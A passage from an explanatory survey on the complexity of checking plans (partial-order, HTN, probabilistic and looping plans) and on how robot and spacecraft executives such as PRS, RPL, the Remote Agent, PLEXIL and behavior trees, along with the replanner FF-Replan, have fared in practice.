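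The table shows the results for three such questions. A problem is in the class coNP, the counterpart of NP for negative answers, if every "no" answer has supporting evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time.

| How the language describes actions | Is this state a possible result? | Is the action possible here? | Does every result meet a given condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula about before and after | Linear time | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
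| PDDL with uncertain outcomes | NP-complete | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| The same, plus steps in sequence | NP-complete | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| The same, with repeated parts written only once | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The last row is much harder because repetition can let a short description represent a very long process, as it can in a task hierarchy.

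Under a standard assumption, again slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, some short PDDL descriptions have no equivalent formula of polynomial size. Scheck and colleagues therefore suggest building planners that work directly with PDDL, or asking experts to write formulas instead of PDDL.

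## Why is it harder to check what a richer plan will do?

Checking a sequence of STRIPS actions is much easier than finding one. A program applies the actions in order from the initial state and tests whether the final state satisfies the goal, which takes time proportional to the plan's length. Conditional effects do not change this, because the program tracks the current state at every step and can compute which effects occur.

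This works because a sequence has only one possible run when the start state is known and outcomes are certain. A richer plan may have many possible runs, or one run far longer than the plan itself.

### Plans that leave the order open

If a plan has twenty steps and leaves their order entirely open, there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to carry it out. Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, found a way to check such plans without going through the orders. (This is the same David Chapman who later built Blockhead.) For steps that name particular objects, a fact is certain to hold when step s begins if two conditions are met:

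- The start state or a step that always comes before s makes the fact true.
- Whenever a step that could come before s makes the fact false, another step always comes between the two and makes it true again.

Chapman called the harmful steps clobberers and the ones that repair the damage white knights.

Suppose two technicians each restart the same pump by switching it off and then on. After both restarts, somebody fills a tank, which requires the pump to be on. The four switching steps can occur in six orders, but the plan always works because each technician switches the pump back on after switching it off. Chapman's test checks combinations of at most three steps, so a twenty-step plan requires checking at most 8,000 combinations per fact.

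The test fails when the effects of actions depend on the state. In one of Chapman's examples, block d has room for two other blocks, and a plan puts a, b and c on it in any order. Each step needs a free space and takes up only one, so no single step is a clobberer, but any two together leave no room for the third. A checker may therefore have to consider sets of steps, and n steps have 2ⁿ subsets.

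Chapman proved that checking is NP-hard in this case by turning a logical formula into a plan. Each of several unordered steps makes one variable true, and a checkpoint can come before or after any of them. Variables set before the checkpoint count as true and the rest as false, so every combination of values corresponds to some order. Later steps with conditional effects evaluate the formula. The plan works in every order exactly when the formula is true for every combination of values.

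Nebel and Bäckström (1994), in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation*, showed that the problem is coNP-complete. It is in coNP because a single bad order proves that a plan is faulty. They also found a gap in Chapman's argument for plans without conditional effects. The test gives the right answer about one step only if the other steps can be carried out, which also has to be checked. They closed the gap by proving that if every precondition of every step passes the test, the plan can be carried out in every order. The proof also covers the goal, which can be treated as the preconditions of an extra final step.

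Two similar questions are harder, even without conditional effects:

- Does a particular fact hold at a particular point in every order, if steps whose preconditions fail simply do nothing? This is coNP-complete, because the checker has to follow the consequences of failed steps. When it checks a whole plan, it can reject the plan as soon as one step might fail.
- Does *at least one* order work? This is NP-complete.

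For plans with conditional effects, Nebel and Bäckström outlined a fast test that never accepts a faulty plan but rejects some good ones. It requires that the same effects occur in every order, and that each effect that does not occur depends on some fact that could never hold at that point.

### Plans that must follow from a hierarchy

In HTN planning, the methods must also be able to produce the plan. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) describes the check as deciding whether the tasks can be decomposed and ordered to match a given executable sequence. In the earlier delivery example, the checker must therefore reject the seven-action plan, even though it delivers both parcels.

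Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that verifying an HTN plan is NP-complete, even if the actions have no preconditions or effects. The hard part is working out which task produced which action. Their proof uses a puzzle called vertex cover. For example, suppose a museum has five rooms and six corridors, and a guard in a room can watch every corridor that leads to it. The puzzle is to decide whether three guards can watch all the corridors.

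To encode the puzzle, the plan to be checked names each room six times, which makes 30 actions. The hierarchy has to account for all of them:

- Two "empty room" tasks each produce all six actions of one room.
- Six corridor tasks each produce one action, for a room at either end of the corridor.
- Twelve filler tasks produce any actions that are left.

If an "empty room" task uses up all of a room's actions, no corridor task can use that room. The plan therefore follows from the hierarchy exactly when two rooms can be left unguarded. A checker that could always match actions to tasks quickly could also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

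Checking takes polynomial time if all methods put their subtasks in a fixed order and planning starts from a single task. The methods then form a context-free grammar, so the checker can use a standard parsing algorithm.

Finding an HTN plan is undecidable in general, but checking one is only NP-complete because the given plan has a fixed length. Unfinished tasks can pile up without limit during the search for a plan, but a plan of ten actions can't come from eleven tasks unless some of them disappear. Behnke and colleagues showed that the checker can handle disappearing tasks as soon as they arise. For a plan of n actions and a hierarchy with c compound tasks, it then needs to consider only sequences of at most about n(c + 1) decompositions.

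### Plans that branch or loop

A plan without loops uses each of its steps at most once. If outcomes are certain and the start state is known, the checker can follow the single possible run. Uncertain outcomes require it to add up probabilities, as in an example from Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998). An agent wants to build a sand castle, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is not. Digging a moat works half the time. If the plan is to dig, dig again if necessary, and build once, there is a moat with probability 3/4, so the plan succeeds with probability

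3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375

If a plan's outcome depends on n random facts, finding its probability of success may require adding up 2ⁿ cases. Deciding whether a loop-free plan succeeds with more than a given probability is PP-complete. The complexity class PP lies between NP and PSPACE and includes problems such as deciding whether more than half of all truth assignments satisfy a formula.

With loops, checking a plan becomes PSPACE-complete even if every outcome is certain. Littman and colleagues proved this with a plan that simulates a memory-limited computer by repeating a single action until the computer accepts its input. Each repetition carries out one step of the computer, so checking whether the plan reaches its goal means determining whether the computer accepts.

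A simpler example has thirty switches that represent a binary number and an action that adds one to it. Starting from zero, the plan "add one until all the switches are on" takes more than a billion steps. Following the run can take a long time but needs little memory, because a checker stores only the current state, the position in the plan and a step count. If the count exceeds the number of possible combinations of state and position, the plan has repeated a combination and will never end.

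Loops make a plan harder to check when the problem describes the world compactly. Littman and colleagues found that plans with and without loops are equally hard to check when the problem lists every state individually.

Checking a plan is even harder when the agent has limited knowledge. Behnke and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Lang and Zanuttini on knowledge-based programs, which are plans whose tests concern what the agent knows. Checking these plans is EXPSPACE-complete with loops and Π₂ᴾ-complete without them, where Π₂ᴾ is a class that contains both NP and coNP.

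The table compares finding with checking. A "small" plan is no larger than the description of the problem.

| Type of plan | Does such a plan exist? | Does this plan work? |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS sequence | PSPACE-complete | One pass through the plan |
| Partly ordered, no conditional effects | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial time |
| Partly ordered, conditional effects | PSPACE-complete | coNP-complete |
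| HTN, fixed order | EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial time |
| HTN, partly open order | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| Small, no loops, uncertain outcomes | As hard as guessing a plan and then doing a PP check | PP-complete |
| Small, with loops | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Finding a small looping plan is in the same complexity class as checking one, because a planner could try every small plan in turn and reuse the same memory for each check.

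### Programs that no checker can handle

If a plan can be any program and its memory has no upper limit, no checker can always determine whether it will end. Alan Turing proved this in 1936. Suppose there were such a checker. Somebody could then write this program:

```
contrary:
    if the checker's answer is "contrary ends": repeat forever
    otherwise: stop
```

Either answer would be wrong, so the checker can't exist.

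The same limit applies to quite simple robots. The loops described earlier, which change counters and test them for zero, can simulate any program with just two counters. Chapman used this fact to show that planning becomes undecidable when an action's effects can depend on the state. A robot could use two piles of blocks as its counters if the piles could be any height.

Most other questions about what a program does are undecidable too. For example, suppose a plan runs a program that never touches a certain valve, then opens that valve. The valve opens only if the program ends, so a checker that could always determine whether the valve will open could also determine whether the program ends. A checker for unrestricted code, including code written by language models, must therefore sometimes answer "don't know" or run forever.

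Many individual programs can still be proved to end. The usual tool is a ranking function, which assigns each state a value that falls on every pass through a loop and cannot fall forever. If the values are whole numbers from zero upward, the condition is

f(s′) < f(s) whenever one pass leads from state s to state s′

For a recursive program, the value must fall with every nested call. For the block-clearing program, this value can be the number of blocks above x, based on the ordering "above" from the earlier proof by induction. The number falls by one with each nested call, and each call makes at most one further call and one move, so the program ends.

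This proof is easier than the proof that the program works, since it doesn't matter whether the inner call leaves y in place. It also holds if the robot's gripper sometimes slips and leaves a block where it was. The recursive program still ends, though A may remain covered. But the loop "while A is not clear, remove the top block" might never end, because a slip leaves the number of blocks above A unchanged.

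Some loops need a ranking function with more than one number. A delivery robot gets closer to its next address on each pass, but after a delivery the next address may be far away. Its ranking function can be the pair (parcels left, distance to the next address), compared by parcels first and by distance only if the parcels are equal. The distance can increase only when the number of parcels decreases, so the pair cannot keep decreasing forever.

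Some useful loops have no ranking function. Suppose the agent on the beach skips the moat:

```
while there is no castle:
    try to build one
```

The state's value would have to fall after each attempt, but a failed attempt leaves the world exactly as it was, so the value stays the same. The loop could in principle run forever but ends with probability 1, like the plan to throw a die until it shows six.

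A proof for such loops can use an average instead. While there is no castle, the expected number of attempts still needed is 4. After one more attempt, it is 0 with probability 1/4 and 4 with probability 3/4, an average of 3, so it falls by one per attempt on average. This argument depends on the success rate being right. Limiting the loop to twenty attempts gives it an ordinary ranking function, the number of attempts left, but there is then about a 0.3 percent chance that the loop will end without a castle.

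### Can an agent find every conflict between its plans?

The philosopher John Pollock argued that an agent in a realistic environment can't check its plans completely even if they contain no loops. In *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* (1998), he considers an agent that plans separately for two goals and then merges the plans. Suppose a household robot plans to bake bread and to charge the car. Each plan works alone, but running the oven and the charger together blows a fuse.

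The argument runs as follows:

1. To be certain that the merged plan works, the agent has to rule out that any step destroys a condition another step needs.
2. Ordinary planners look up each action's effects in a complete list. A realistic agent has no such list, so it has to work out the effects from general knowledge, such as facts about fuses and currents.
3. If this knowledge is written in first-order logic, a program can eventually find every conclusion that follows from it. But when a conclusion does *not* follow, no program can always establish this, so the search may go on forever.
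4. An agent that waits for certainty may therefore never act. It should assume that its plans are compatible unless it finds a conflict, and revise them if it does.

Pollock also proved that if a program can list all the true statements of the form "action A in circumstances C leads to G", but no program can always tell whether such a statement is true, then no program can list exactly the correct pairs of problems and plans. Some plans work only if a certain action does *not* destroy a certain condition, so a program that could list all the correct plans could also list the harmful effects that don't exist. With that list and the list of effects that do exist, a program could always tell whether a statement is true, which contradicts the assumption.

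The second premise doesn't hold for every planner. Pollock exempts applications where people supply all the relevant knowledge in advance. In those applications, Chapman's test finds every conflict in polynomial time for plain STRIPS plans. But the test can only find conflicts that follow from the knowledge people supplied. If nobody recorded that the oven and charger share a fuse, it will miss any conflict that causes.

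Whether the third premise holds depends on the agent's language. An agent that reasons about finitely many facts in a simpler logic can always determine whether its plans conflict, though this may take a long time. Its plans should still be open to correction, because it may learn something new after the check. Incomplete knowledge is therefore enough to support Pollock's conclusion, whether or not conflicts are computable.

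The weakest step in Pollock's argument is the claim that an agent requiring certainty "would be unable to complete and execute any of its plans". This doesn't follow from the theorem, which shows only that the agent can't always prove its plans compatible. A cautious agent could still act by carrying out only the plans it can prove safe, such as plans that use separate rooms and separate electrical circuits. It would miss some good plans, as Nebel and Bäckström's fast test does.

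*Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans* (Pollock, 1998) describes a planner, built on the OSCAR reasoning system, that assumes a plan will work and corrects it if it finds a conflict. The planner records which step provides each condition that a later step needs. It then searches for ways the plan's own steps could make that condition false, much as it would search for a plan to achieve a goal. If it has found no conflict by the time it needs to act, it goes ahead. This is reasonable when the robot can repair the damage, as by replacing a blown fuse, but less so when nobody can undo the step.

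### What partial checks leave uncovered

Tests show that a plan works in the cases somebody tried. If a plan passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from the situations it will meet, we can be about 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than 0.3 percent of them. This estimate no longer applies if the real situations differ from the tested ones. Tests are especially likely to miss rare combinations of timing, and one such fault in NASA's Remote Agent appeared only in flight.

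**Bounded checks** cover every case up to some limit, such as all towers of at most ten blocks or all runs of at most a hundred steps. They find any fault within the limit, however rare, but they don't show that the plan works beyond it unless a separate proof, like Hu and Levesque's for one-dimensional problems, shows that larger cases behave the same way.

**Supplied invariants** can cover cases of every size. An invariant is a statement that is true before and after each pass through a loop. If a person supplies one, the checker only has to show that it holds at the start, that one pass preserves it, and that it implies the goal once the loop's exit condition is met. For recursive programs, the person instead supplies a statement about what each call leaves unchanged, such as Manna and Waldinger's stronger claim about the blocks below x. The machine then doesn't have to come up with the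 claim itself, which is the hardest step to automate.

An invariant does not show that the plan ends. The loop "while A is not clear, do nothing" passes all three checks, because A is clear if the loop ever finishes. Ruling out such loops also requires a ranking function.

**Restricting the language** can make fully automatic checking possible. Golog, a robot programming language that Hector Levesque, Ray Reiter and colleagues developed in the 1990s, combines logical descriptions of actions with tests, loops, procedures and open choices. Checking unrestricted Golog programs is undecidable. In 2014, Jens Claßen, Gerhard Lakemeyer and colleagues identified a decidable fragment that includes programs meant to run forever, such as a delivery robot's control program. The fragment restricts the logic used to describe the world, the effects actions can have, and how programs use actions. They showed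 that lifting any one of these restrictions makes the problem undecidable again.

Giuseppe De Giacomo, Yves Lespérance and Fabio Patrizi instead limited how many objects can be involved in facts that are true at the same time. New objects may keep arriving, so a warehouse robot can handle an endless stream of parcels as long as the number in the warehouse never exceeds a fixed limit. Because of this limit, a single check can't cover the block-clearing program for towers of every height.

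All these proofs are about the world as the action descriptions define it. If the gripper's description omits that it can slip, a plan can pass every check and still leave block A covered.

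## How have robots and spacecraft fared with rich plan languages?

A plan that passed every check can still fail because a gripper slips, a door is closed or a drive takes twice as long as expected. The executive, the software that carries out plans on a robot or spacecraft, therefore has to do more than send commands in order. Verma, Jónsson and colleagues (2005) report in *Survey of Command Execution Systems for NASA Spacecraft and Robots* that planners usually leave out tests that catch violated assumptions, loops that retry an action until it succeeds, and detailed conditions to check before each action. An executive may also have to stop an action that takes too long, or keep the batteries warm while the robot drives.

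Most spacecraft at the time used much simpler plans. Operators sent command sequences in which each command started at a fixed time or right after another one finished. They had to allow for the longest time each activity could take. If three activities take 10 to 30 minutes each, a timed sequence reserves 90 minutes even when the work takes 40. After a fault, a spacecraft might abandon its whole plan, including parts it could still have carried out safely.

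### Choosing a procedure at the last moment

In the 1980s, Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) and James Firby's Reactive Action Packages (RAP) took a different approach. Both store a library of small procedures and choose among them during execution. A PRS procedure specifies the event and the situation that trigger it, the steps to take and the subgoals they achieve. A robot that has to get into the next room might have these procedures:

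| Situation | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Door open | Drive through |
| Door closed, hand empty | Open the door, drive through |
| Door closed, hand full | Put the load down, open the door, pick the load up, drive through |

RAP puts all the tactics for one goal into a package, together with the checks that show whether they worked. If somebody closes a door as the robot approaches, the robot turns to the second or third tactic, so nobody has to write a branch for a door that closes at that moment. RAP also schedules packages by priority, so an urgent one can interrupt another.

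These libraries resemble HTN methods. However, an HTN planner explores where a choice leads before the robot moves, while PRS and RAP commit to it immediately. This lets them react quickly but can lead them into dead ends. A robot with a weak battery might take a long corridor because its door is open, and run out of power halfway. According to Verma and colleagues, PRS has no planner to prevent this, although RAP can work with an external one. PRS nevertheless ran on several mobile robots and in a simulation of the space shuttle.

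### Should an agent run its plan like a program?

Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, objected to the whole idea of an executive that runs a plan mechanically. In that arrangement, they wrote, "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb". They gave four reasons to doubt it:

- Finding a correct program is computationally intractable, and it gets harder as descriptions of actions become more realistic.
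- The world changes in ways the planner did not foresee. Some changes are opportunities, which are especially easy to miss. A robot on its way to the kitchen for a pen may pass one on a desk, but no precondition fails, so it keeps going.
- A mechanical executive needs every detail in the plan, so the planner has to settle questions that the executive could answer better on the spot.
- The instruction "put A on B" assumes that the executive can tell which objects are A and B. With luggage at an airport or turns on a highway, this can take a lot of knowledge about the world.

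They were also dissatisfied with making a new plan after each failure, which they compared to waiting for your car to hit something before you change direction.

Agre and Chapman thought an agent should use a plan the way a person uses directions from a friend, as one source of help in deciding what to do next. Their program Pengi showed how much an agent could do without a plan. It played a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. If no cube is in line with a bee, the penguin may have to kick a cube so that it stops against another in the right place, then kick it again. A conventional planner might write this as a four-step plan, but Pengi decides what to do at each moment, using a simulated visual system and logic circuits without memory. It identifies objects by their role, such as "the bee I am chasing", so it doesn't need a permanent name for each bee.

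The first objection concerns worst cases. The second and third are objections to a rigid executive more than to plans with control flow, and PRS and RAP already left many decisions until execution. Agre and Chapman's alternative also makes plans harder to check, because a proof about a plan's text doesn't establish what an agent will do if the agent is free to interpret the plan.

### Rewriting a program while the robot runs it

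McDermott (1992), in *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior*, kept plans as programs but let the robot improve them. McDermott's Reactive Plan Language (RPL) has loops, local variables, interrupts and parallel processes. The robot operates in a simulated grid of locations, where it can see only nearby objects and sometimes fails to grasp them.

The planner doesn't have to discover a program from nothing, because each job that a user gives the robot is already a working program. Running all the jobs together provides a default plan, which should usually succeed, if slowly. While the robot carries it out, the planner looks for something better:

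1. It simulates the plan several times. The interpreter that controls the robot also runs the simulation, but records predicted events instead of moving anything.
2. It scores each simulated run by adding up the value of the jobs that succeed and subtracting the cost of the time they take. The plan's score is the average.
3. Programs called critics search the records for flaws. Each flaw comes with a repair and a generous estimate of how much the repair would help.
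4. The planner applies the repair for the worst flaw in the most promising plan, then simulates the result.
5. If the new plan scores better, the robot drops the old one and starts on the new one.

In one example, a robot has two jobs. The first is to carry a box to location (10, 10) without letting go, and the second is to wait a while and then open its hand. If the robot ran both at once, it would drop the box on the way, pick it up again and continue. A critic finds the drop in the simulation and estimates that preventing it would save the time needed to pick the box up. The repair adds one ordering constraint, so that the robot opens its hand only after it arrives.

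Other flaws have several possible repairs. A robot with two hands and three balls to deliver can drop some off before collecting the rest, or fetch a box to carry them in. The planner can simulate both repairs. It can also delete one of the user's jobs if the job isn't worth the effort.

McDermott compared the robot's performance with and without the planner. The results were preliminary, but he concluded that the planner could find improvements soon enough for the robot to use them, and that the robot could often cope with a sudden change of plan.

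But changing plans partway through caused new problems. If a robot has to send up three puffs of smoke and gets a new plan after two, it starts again and sends up five in total. McDermott therefore allowed only jobs that the robot can pursue by looking at the current state of the world, such as "go to location (4, 4)". If the plan changed just after the robot grasped a ball but before it recorded this, the robot could later go looking for the ball it was already holding. RPL had a construct to protect such updates, but the plan's writer had to remember to use it. The planner could also take so long to decide that the robot should start at A that the robot had already reached B, and then send it back.

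### The Remote Agent stops in flight

NASA's Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 in May 1999. A planner on board produced flexible plans with parallel activities, and an executive broke these down into commands. A third component, Livingstone, diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. The executive's programmers used ESL, the Execution Support Language, which extends Lisp with parallel tasks, resource management and recovery from failures. Its designer cared more about making ESL convenient for programmers than about making it easy for other software to analyze.

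Tasks running at the same time can interfere, for example if one turns a camera on while another turns it off. A task in the Remote Agent therefore had to lock any condition it was meant to bring about, such as "the camera is on". A monitoring program compared the locks with the spacecraft's actual state and stayed idle until something changed.

In 1997, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center examined this part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker. A model checker explores every state that a finite model can reach, including every order in which parallel tasks can take their steps. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* reports that the group reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model. Building the model took about twelve person-weeks, and each run of the checker took at most twenty seconds. The group found five errors, four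 of which occurred only when tasks interleaved in unexpected ways. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them.

One of these errors was in the monitoring program. It checked whether anything had changed and, if not, slept until the next signal. If a signal came between the check and the sleep, the program missed it. Havelund and colleagues suggested making the check and the sleep a critical section, which other tasks cannot interrupt.

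The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of May 17, 1999. About twenty hours later, engineers noticed that the agent had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. The spacecraft was healthy, but the agent's executive had stopped making progress.

The cause was the same kind of error in another part of the executive. Two tasks took turns waking each other, and each ran a loop like this:

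```
repeat forever:
    if no new signal has arrived:
        wait for a signal
    note how many signals have arrived so far
    send a signal to the other task
```

The fault was in the short gap between the second and third lines:

| Moment | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees no new signal and decides to wait | Is still working |
| 2 | Has not started waiting yet | Sends its signal |
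| 3 | Starts waiting for a signal that has already come | Waits for the first task's reply |

Neither task could continue until the other did, which programmers call deadlock. It had not happened in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the two tasks had passed through this gap safely thousands of times on the ground. The 1997 analysis could not have caught the error because the faulty code was written after that analysis ended.

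The team found the cause by that afternoon and prepared a correction. Mission managers decided not to send it, since there was too little time to test it and the deadlock was unlikely to happen again. The same concern had shaped the months before the flight, when a review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes because every change called for more testing. On Friday, the Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario with the faulty code still in place and completed the remaining 30 percent of its objectives. (Ron Garret, who developed ESL, recalled in *Lisping at JPL* (2002) that the team had fixed the error during the flight.)

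Meanwhile, the Ames group tried to find the error without being told what it was. On Friday afternoon, some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code. The others received these lines on Saturday and had a Java model by Sunday morning. Their tool Java PathFinder translated the model for SPIN, which found the deadlock. To keep the number of states finite, they made the signal counter cycle through 0, 1 and 2. Their experience from 1997 helped a great deal, because members of both teams recognized the pattern.

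Checking the spacecraft's plan would not have prevented the failure, because the plan correctly specified when to turn off the engine and the error was in the program that carried it out. ESL was apparently supposed to prevent this kind of error. According to an article in The New Stack, which Sharkey shared on a programming forum, Garret said that a programmer had bypassed the language's safety guarantees by calling a lower-level Lisp function.

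Nayak and colleagues believed that the experiment had made NASA more willing to use highly autonomous systems. Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, called the experiment a technological success but "a political disaster", and said that no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control since.

### PLEXIL and predictable execution

NASA researchers and their colleagues later designed the Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL) to make execution easier to predict. A PLEXIL plan is a tree of nodes, each with conditions that determine when it starts, ends, repeats or fails. Estlin, Jónsson and colleagues (2006), in *Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL)*, give an example of a rover looking for a target:

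| Node | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Immediately | When the target is in view, or at time 10 |
| Take a navigation picture | After the drive, if it ran out of time | When the picture is done |
| Take a panoramic picture | After the drive, if the target is in view | When the picture is done |
| Turn on the heater | Whenever the temperature is below 0 °C | At 10 °C |

Although the plan has a time limit, a branch and a background activity, it always behaves the same way if the rover receives the same readings in the same order. Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu (2007) proved this in *A Formal Analysis Framework for PLEXIL* using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof.

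Suppose x is 0, y is 1, and two nodes run at the same time, one copying y into x and the other copying x into y. In ordinary parallel code, both variables may end up as 1 or both as 0, depending on which copy happens first. PLEXIL reads both old values before it writes either new one, so the values always swap. If two nodes write to the same variable, their priorities determine which write succeeds. The executive finishes all the changes that one outside event causes before it handles the next event.

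A PLEXIL plan can still get stuck if two of its nodes wait for each other. But it will get stuck every time it receives the same readings, so engineers can reproduce the problem on the ground.

PLEXIL plans can also run forever, because the language can express any computation. Dowek and colleagues give the example of a node that starts with x = 0 and keeps adding 1 as long as x is at least 0. The executive finishes all internal changes before it handles another event, so it would never respond to the outside world again. They proposed limiting how many times a node can repeat between events. The executive then always reaches the next event, though possibly before it has finished the internal changes.

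In *A Formal Interactive Verification Environment for the Plan Execution Interchange Language*, Rocha, Cadavid and colleagues (2012) added a graphical tool with model checking for PLEXIL plans. The PLEXIL user's guide, updated in 2024, lists uses in robotics, unmanned vehicles and automating human habitats.

### What behavior trees can express

Behavior trees began in video games, where they control characters, and later spread to robotics. The leaves of a tree are tests and actions. Each reports success, failure or that it is still running. A sequence node tries its children in order until one fails or is still running, while a fallback node tries them until one succeeds or is still running. For example, a cleaning robot might have this tree:

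```
fallback:
    sequence: battery is low; go to the charger
    sequence: litter is in view; pick it up
    patrol the corridor
```

The robot starts again from the top of its plan many times a second. If the battery runs low while it is picking up litter, the next pass sends it to the charger. A finite-state controller would need a transition to the charging state from every other state.

Starting from the top also means that a plain behavior tree remembers nothing. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, describe any controller as a function f from the whole history of inputs to an action. For a plain behavior tree, only the latest input matters:

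f(x₀, x₁, ..., xₙ) = r(xₙ)

Suppose the cleaning robot has to patrol from one end of the corridor to the other and back, and it can sense only whether it is at the west end, at the east end or in between. In between, the input is the same whichever way the robot is heading, so a plain tree always sends it the same way. The robot goes to one end and stays near it. A controller with two internal states, "heading east" and "heading west", can patrol the whole corridor.

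A behavior tree can do this too if it can store its direction in a variable. Biggar and colleagues show that such variables make behavior trees as expressive as finite-state controllers, but harder to read, because a reader can no longer tell what the robot will do from the tree and the current input alone.

Most widely used behavior tree software has such a shared memory, called a blackboard. Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues (2024), in *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees*, worked out what happens when the blackboard can hold unlimited whole numbers:

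| Memory | Equivalent to | Consequence for checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | Less than a finite-state controller | Each input has one fixed response |
| Blackboard with finitely many possible contents | A finite-state controller | A model checker can in principle cover every state |
| Blackboard with unlimited whole numbers | Any computer program | No checker can handle every tree |

The last result holds because one unlimited number can store the entire memory of a computer, with each digit representing one memory cell. Even a tiny tree can then be hard to analyse. Serbinowska and colleagues give a five-node tree that halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 6, it produces 3, 10, 5 and so on. The Collatz conjecture, a famously difficult problem in mathematics, says that this process reaches 1 from every positive starting number.

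Automatic checking can work for quite large trees if memory is finite. Serbinowska and colleagues' tool BehaVerify handled trees with 20,000 nodes, compared with 200 for a competing tool. BehaVerify can check that something good eventually happens, as well as that something bad never does.

### Predicting an action and performing it

The Remote Agent had another problem besides the deadlock. Verma and colleagues attribute it to subtle, undocumented differences between the models that its planner, executive and diagnosis software used. Such differences easily arise because planning and acting need different information. Malik Ghallab, Dana Nau and Paolo Traverso distinguish descriptive models, which specify what an action changes, from operational models, which specify how to perform it. For opening a door, the two might look like this:

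| Descriptive model | Operational model |
|---|---|
| Precondition: the robot is at a closed door. Effect: the door is open. | Find the handle and grip it. If the grip slips, try again. Turn the handle and pull. If the door does not move, push. If it still does not move, report failure. |

A planner can apply the descriptive model to millions of states, but the model doesn't include instructions for what to do when the robot's grip slips. If somebody changes the procedure without updating the model, the planner will predict the wrong result.

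NASA researchers tried two ways of using a single model for both planning and execution. In IDEA, every part of the system planned with the same declarative model, even when it only had to choose the next action. This removed the differences between the planning and execution models, but execution could halt if the planner did not respond in time. PROPEL used procedures with loops and conditionals for both planning and execution, and its planner could simulate them.

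Patra, Mason, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso also used procedures for both acting and planning in work published in 2021. Their Refinement Acting Engine (RAE), based on PRS, chooses among stored procedures during execution. Before choosing, it can call a planner, UPOM, which simulates the procedures many times with randomly chosen outcomes. UPOM runs more simulations of the options that have done well so far, and it can recommend one whenever time runs out. In simulated robot tasks, RAE was more efficient and succeeded more often with UPOM than without it. If the world doesn't change on its own, UPOM's choices approach the best available ones as the number of simulations grows.

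UPOM doesn't need a separate description of what a whole procedure achieves, but it still has to predict the results of the procedure's basic commands.

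## Can simple plans with replanning replace conditional plans?

UPOM runs many simulations before each choice because an action can turn out in several ways. A replanning agent instead plans as if every action had one certain outcome, starts carrying out the plan, and makes a new one when something unexpected happens.

The argument for replanning is that an agent only has to handle the failures that actually happen. Suppose a job takes twenty moves, each move fails one time in ten, and a failure only means trying again. A conditional plan must cover every possible failure, which is why such plans are so much harder to find than classical ones. An agent that replans will run into about two failures, so it needs about three classical plans, one at the start and one after each failure.

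### An unexpected winner

In 2004, the International Planning Competition included problems with uncertain outcomes for the first time. A server sent each planner the current state, the planner replied with one action, and the server picked an outcome at random and sent back the new state. Planners had fifteen minutes for up to thirty attempts at each problem. Most of them reasoned about probabilities, but the overall winner, FF-Replan, ignored them once it had simplified the problem. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe how it works:

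1. Replace every uncertain action with a predictable one that always has the most likely outcome.
2. Find a plan for this simplified problem with FF, a fast classical planner.
3. Carry out the plan until the world enters a state that the plan did not predict.
4. Return to step 2, starting from that state.

A later version of FF-Replan keeps all the outcomes of each action and lets FF plan as if it could choose among them, as many planners for strong cyclic policies do. If the plan requires a die to show six and it shows two, FF-Replan plans again.

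The winning version succeeded in all 30 attempts at each of 12 of the 14 problems about stacking blocks or delivering boxes. In these problems, an agent may drop a block or drive to the wrong city, but it can always recover. On the other six problems, the winning version succeeded in only 54 of 180 attempts. The table shows four of these six problems.

| Problem | Difficulty | Most likely outcome only | All outcomes | Best other planner |
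|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocks | Putting down a block may destroy what is under it | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Flat tires | Only one of two routes has spare tires | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Moving two disks at once is quicker but may ruin the puzzle | 0 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Air travel | Each attempt to complete a journey will probably fail | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

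The flat-tire row leaves out a planner that benefited from a fault in the server. The air travel result shows the danger of keeping only the most likely outcome. An attempt usually fails, so the simplified problem contained no way to arrive, and FF found no plan. With all the outcomes available, FF-Replan kept trying until it arrived.

The organizers, Younes, Littman and colleagues, concluded in *The First Probabilistic Track of IPC* that adding random failures to a predictable problem is not enough to make it interesting, because straightforward replanning can deal with them. The next competition, in 2006, did not fully solve this. Nobody entered FF-Replan, but Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems, and it had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of nine domains. They attributed this partly to problems that didn't need very careful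 planning, and partly to luck in a new flat-tire domain. FF-Replan's solutions could also be long, averaging 73 actions per success in the blocks domain, compared with 37 for a planner that solved every problem.

### When the agent can't recover

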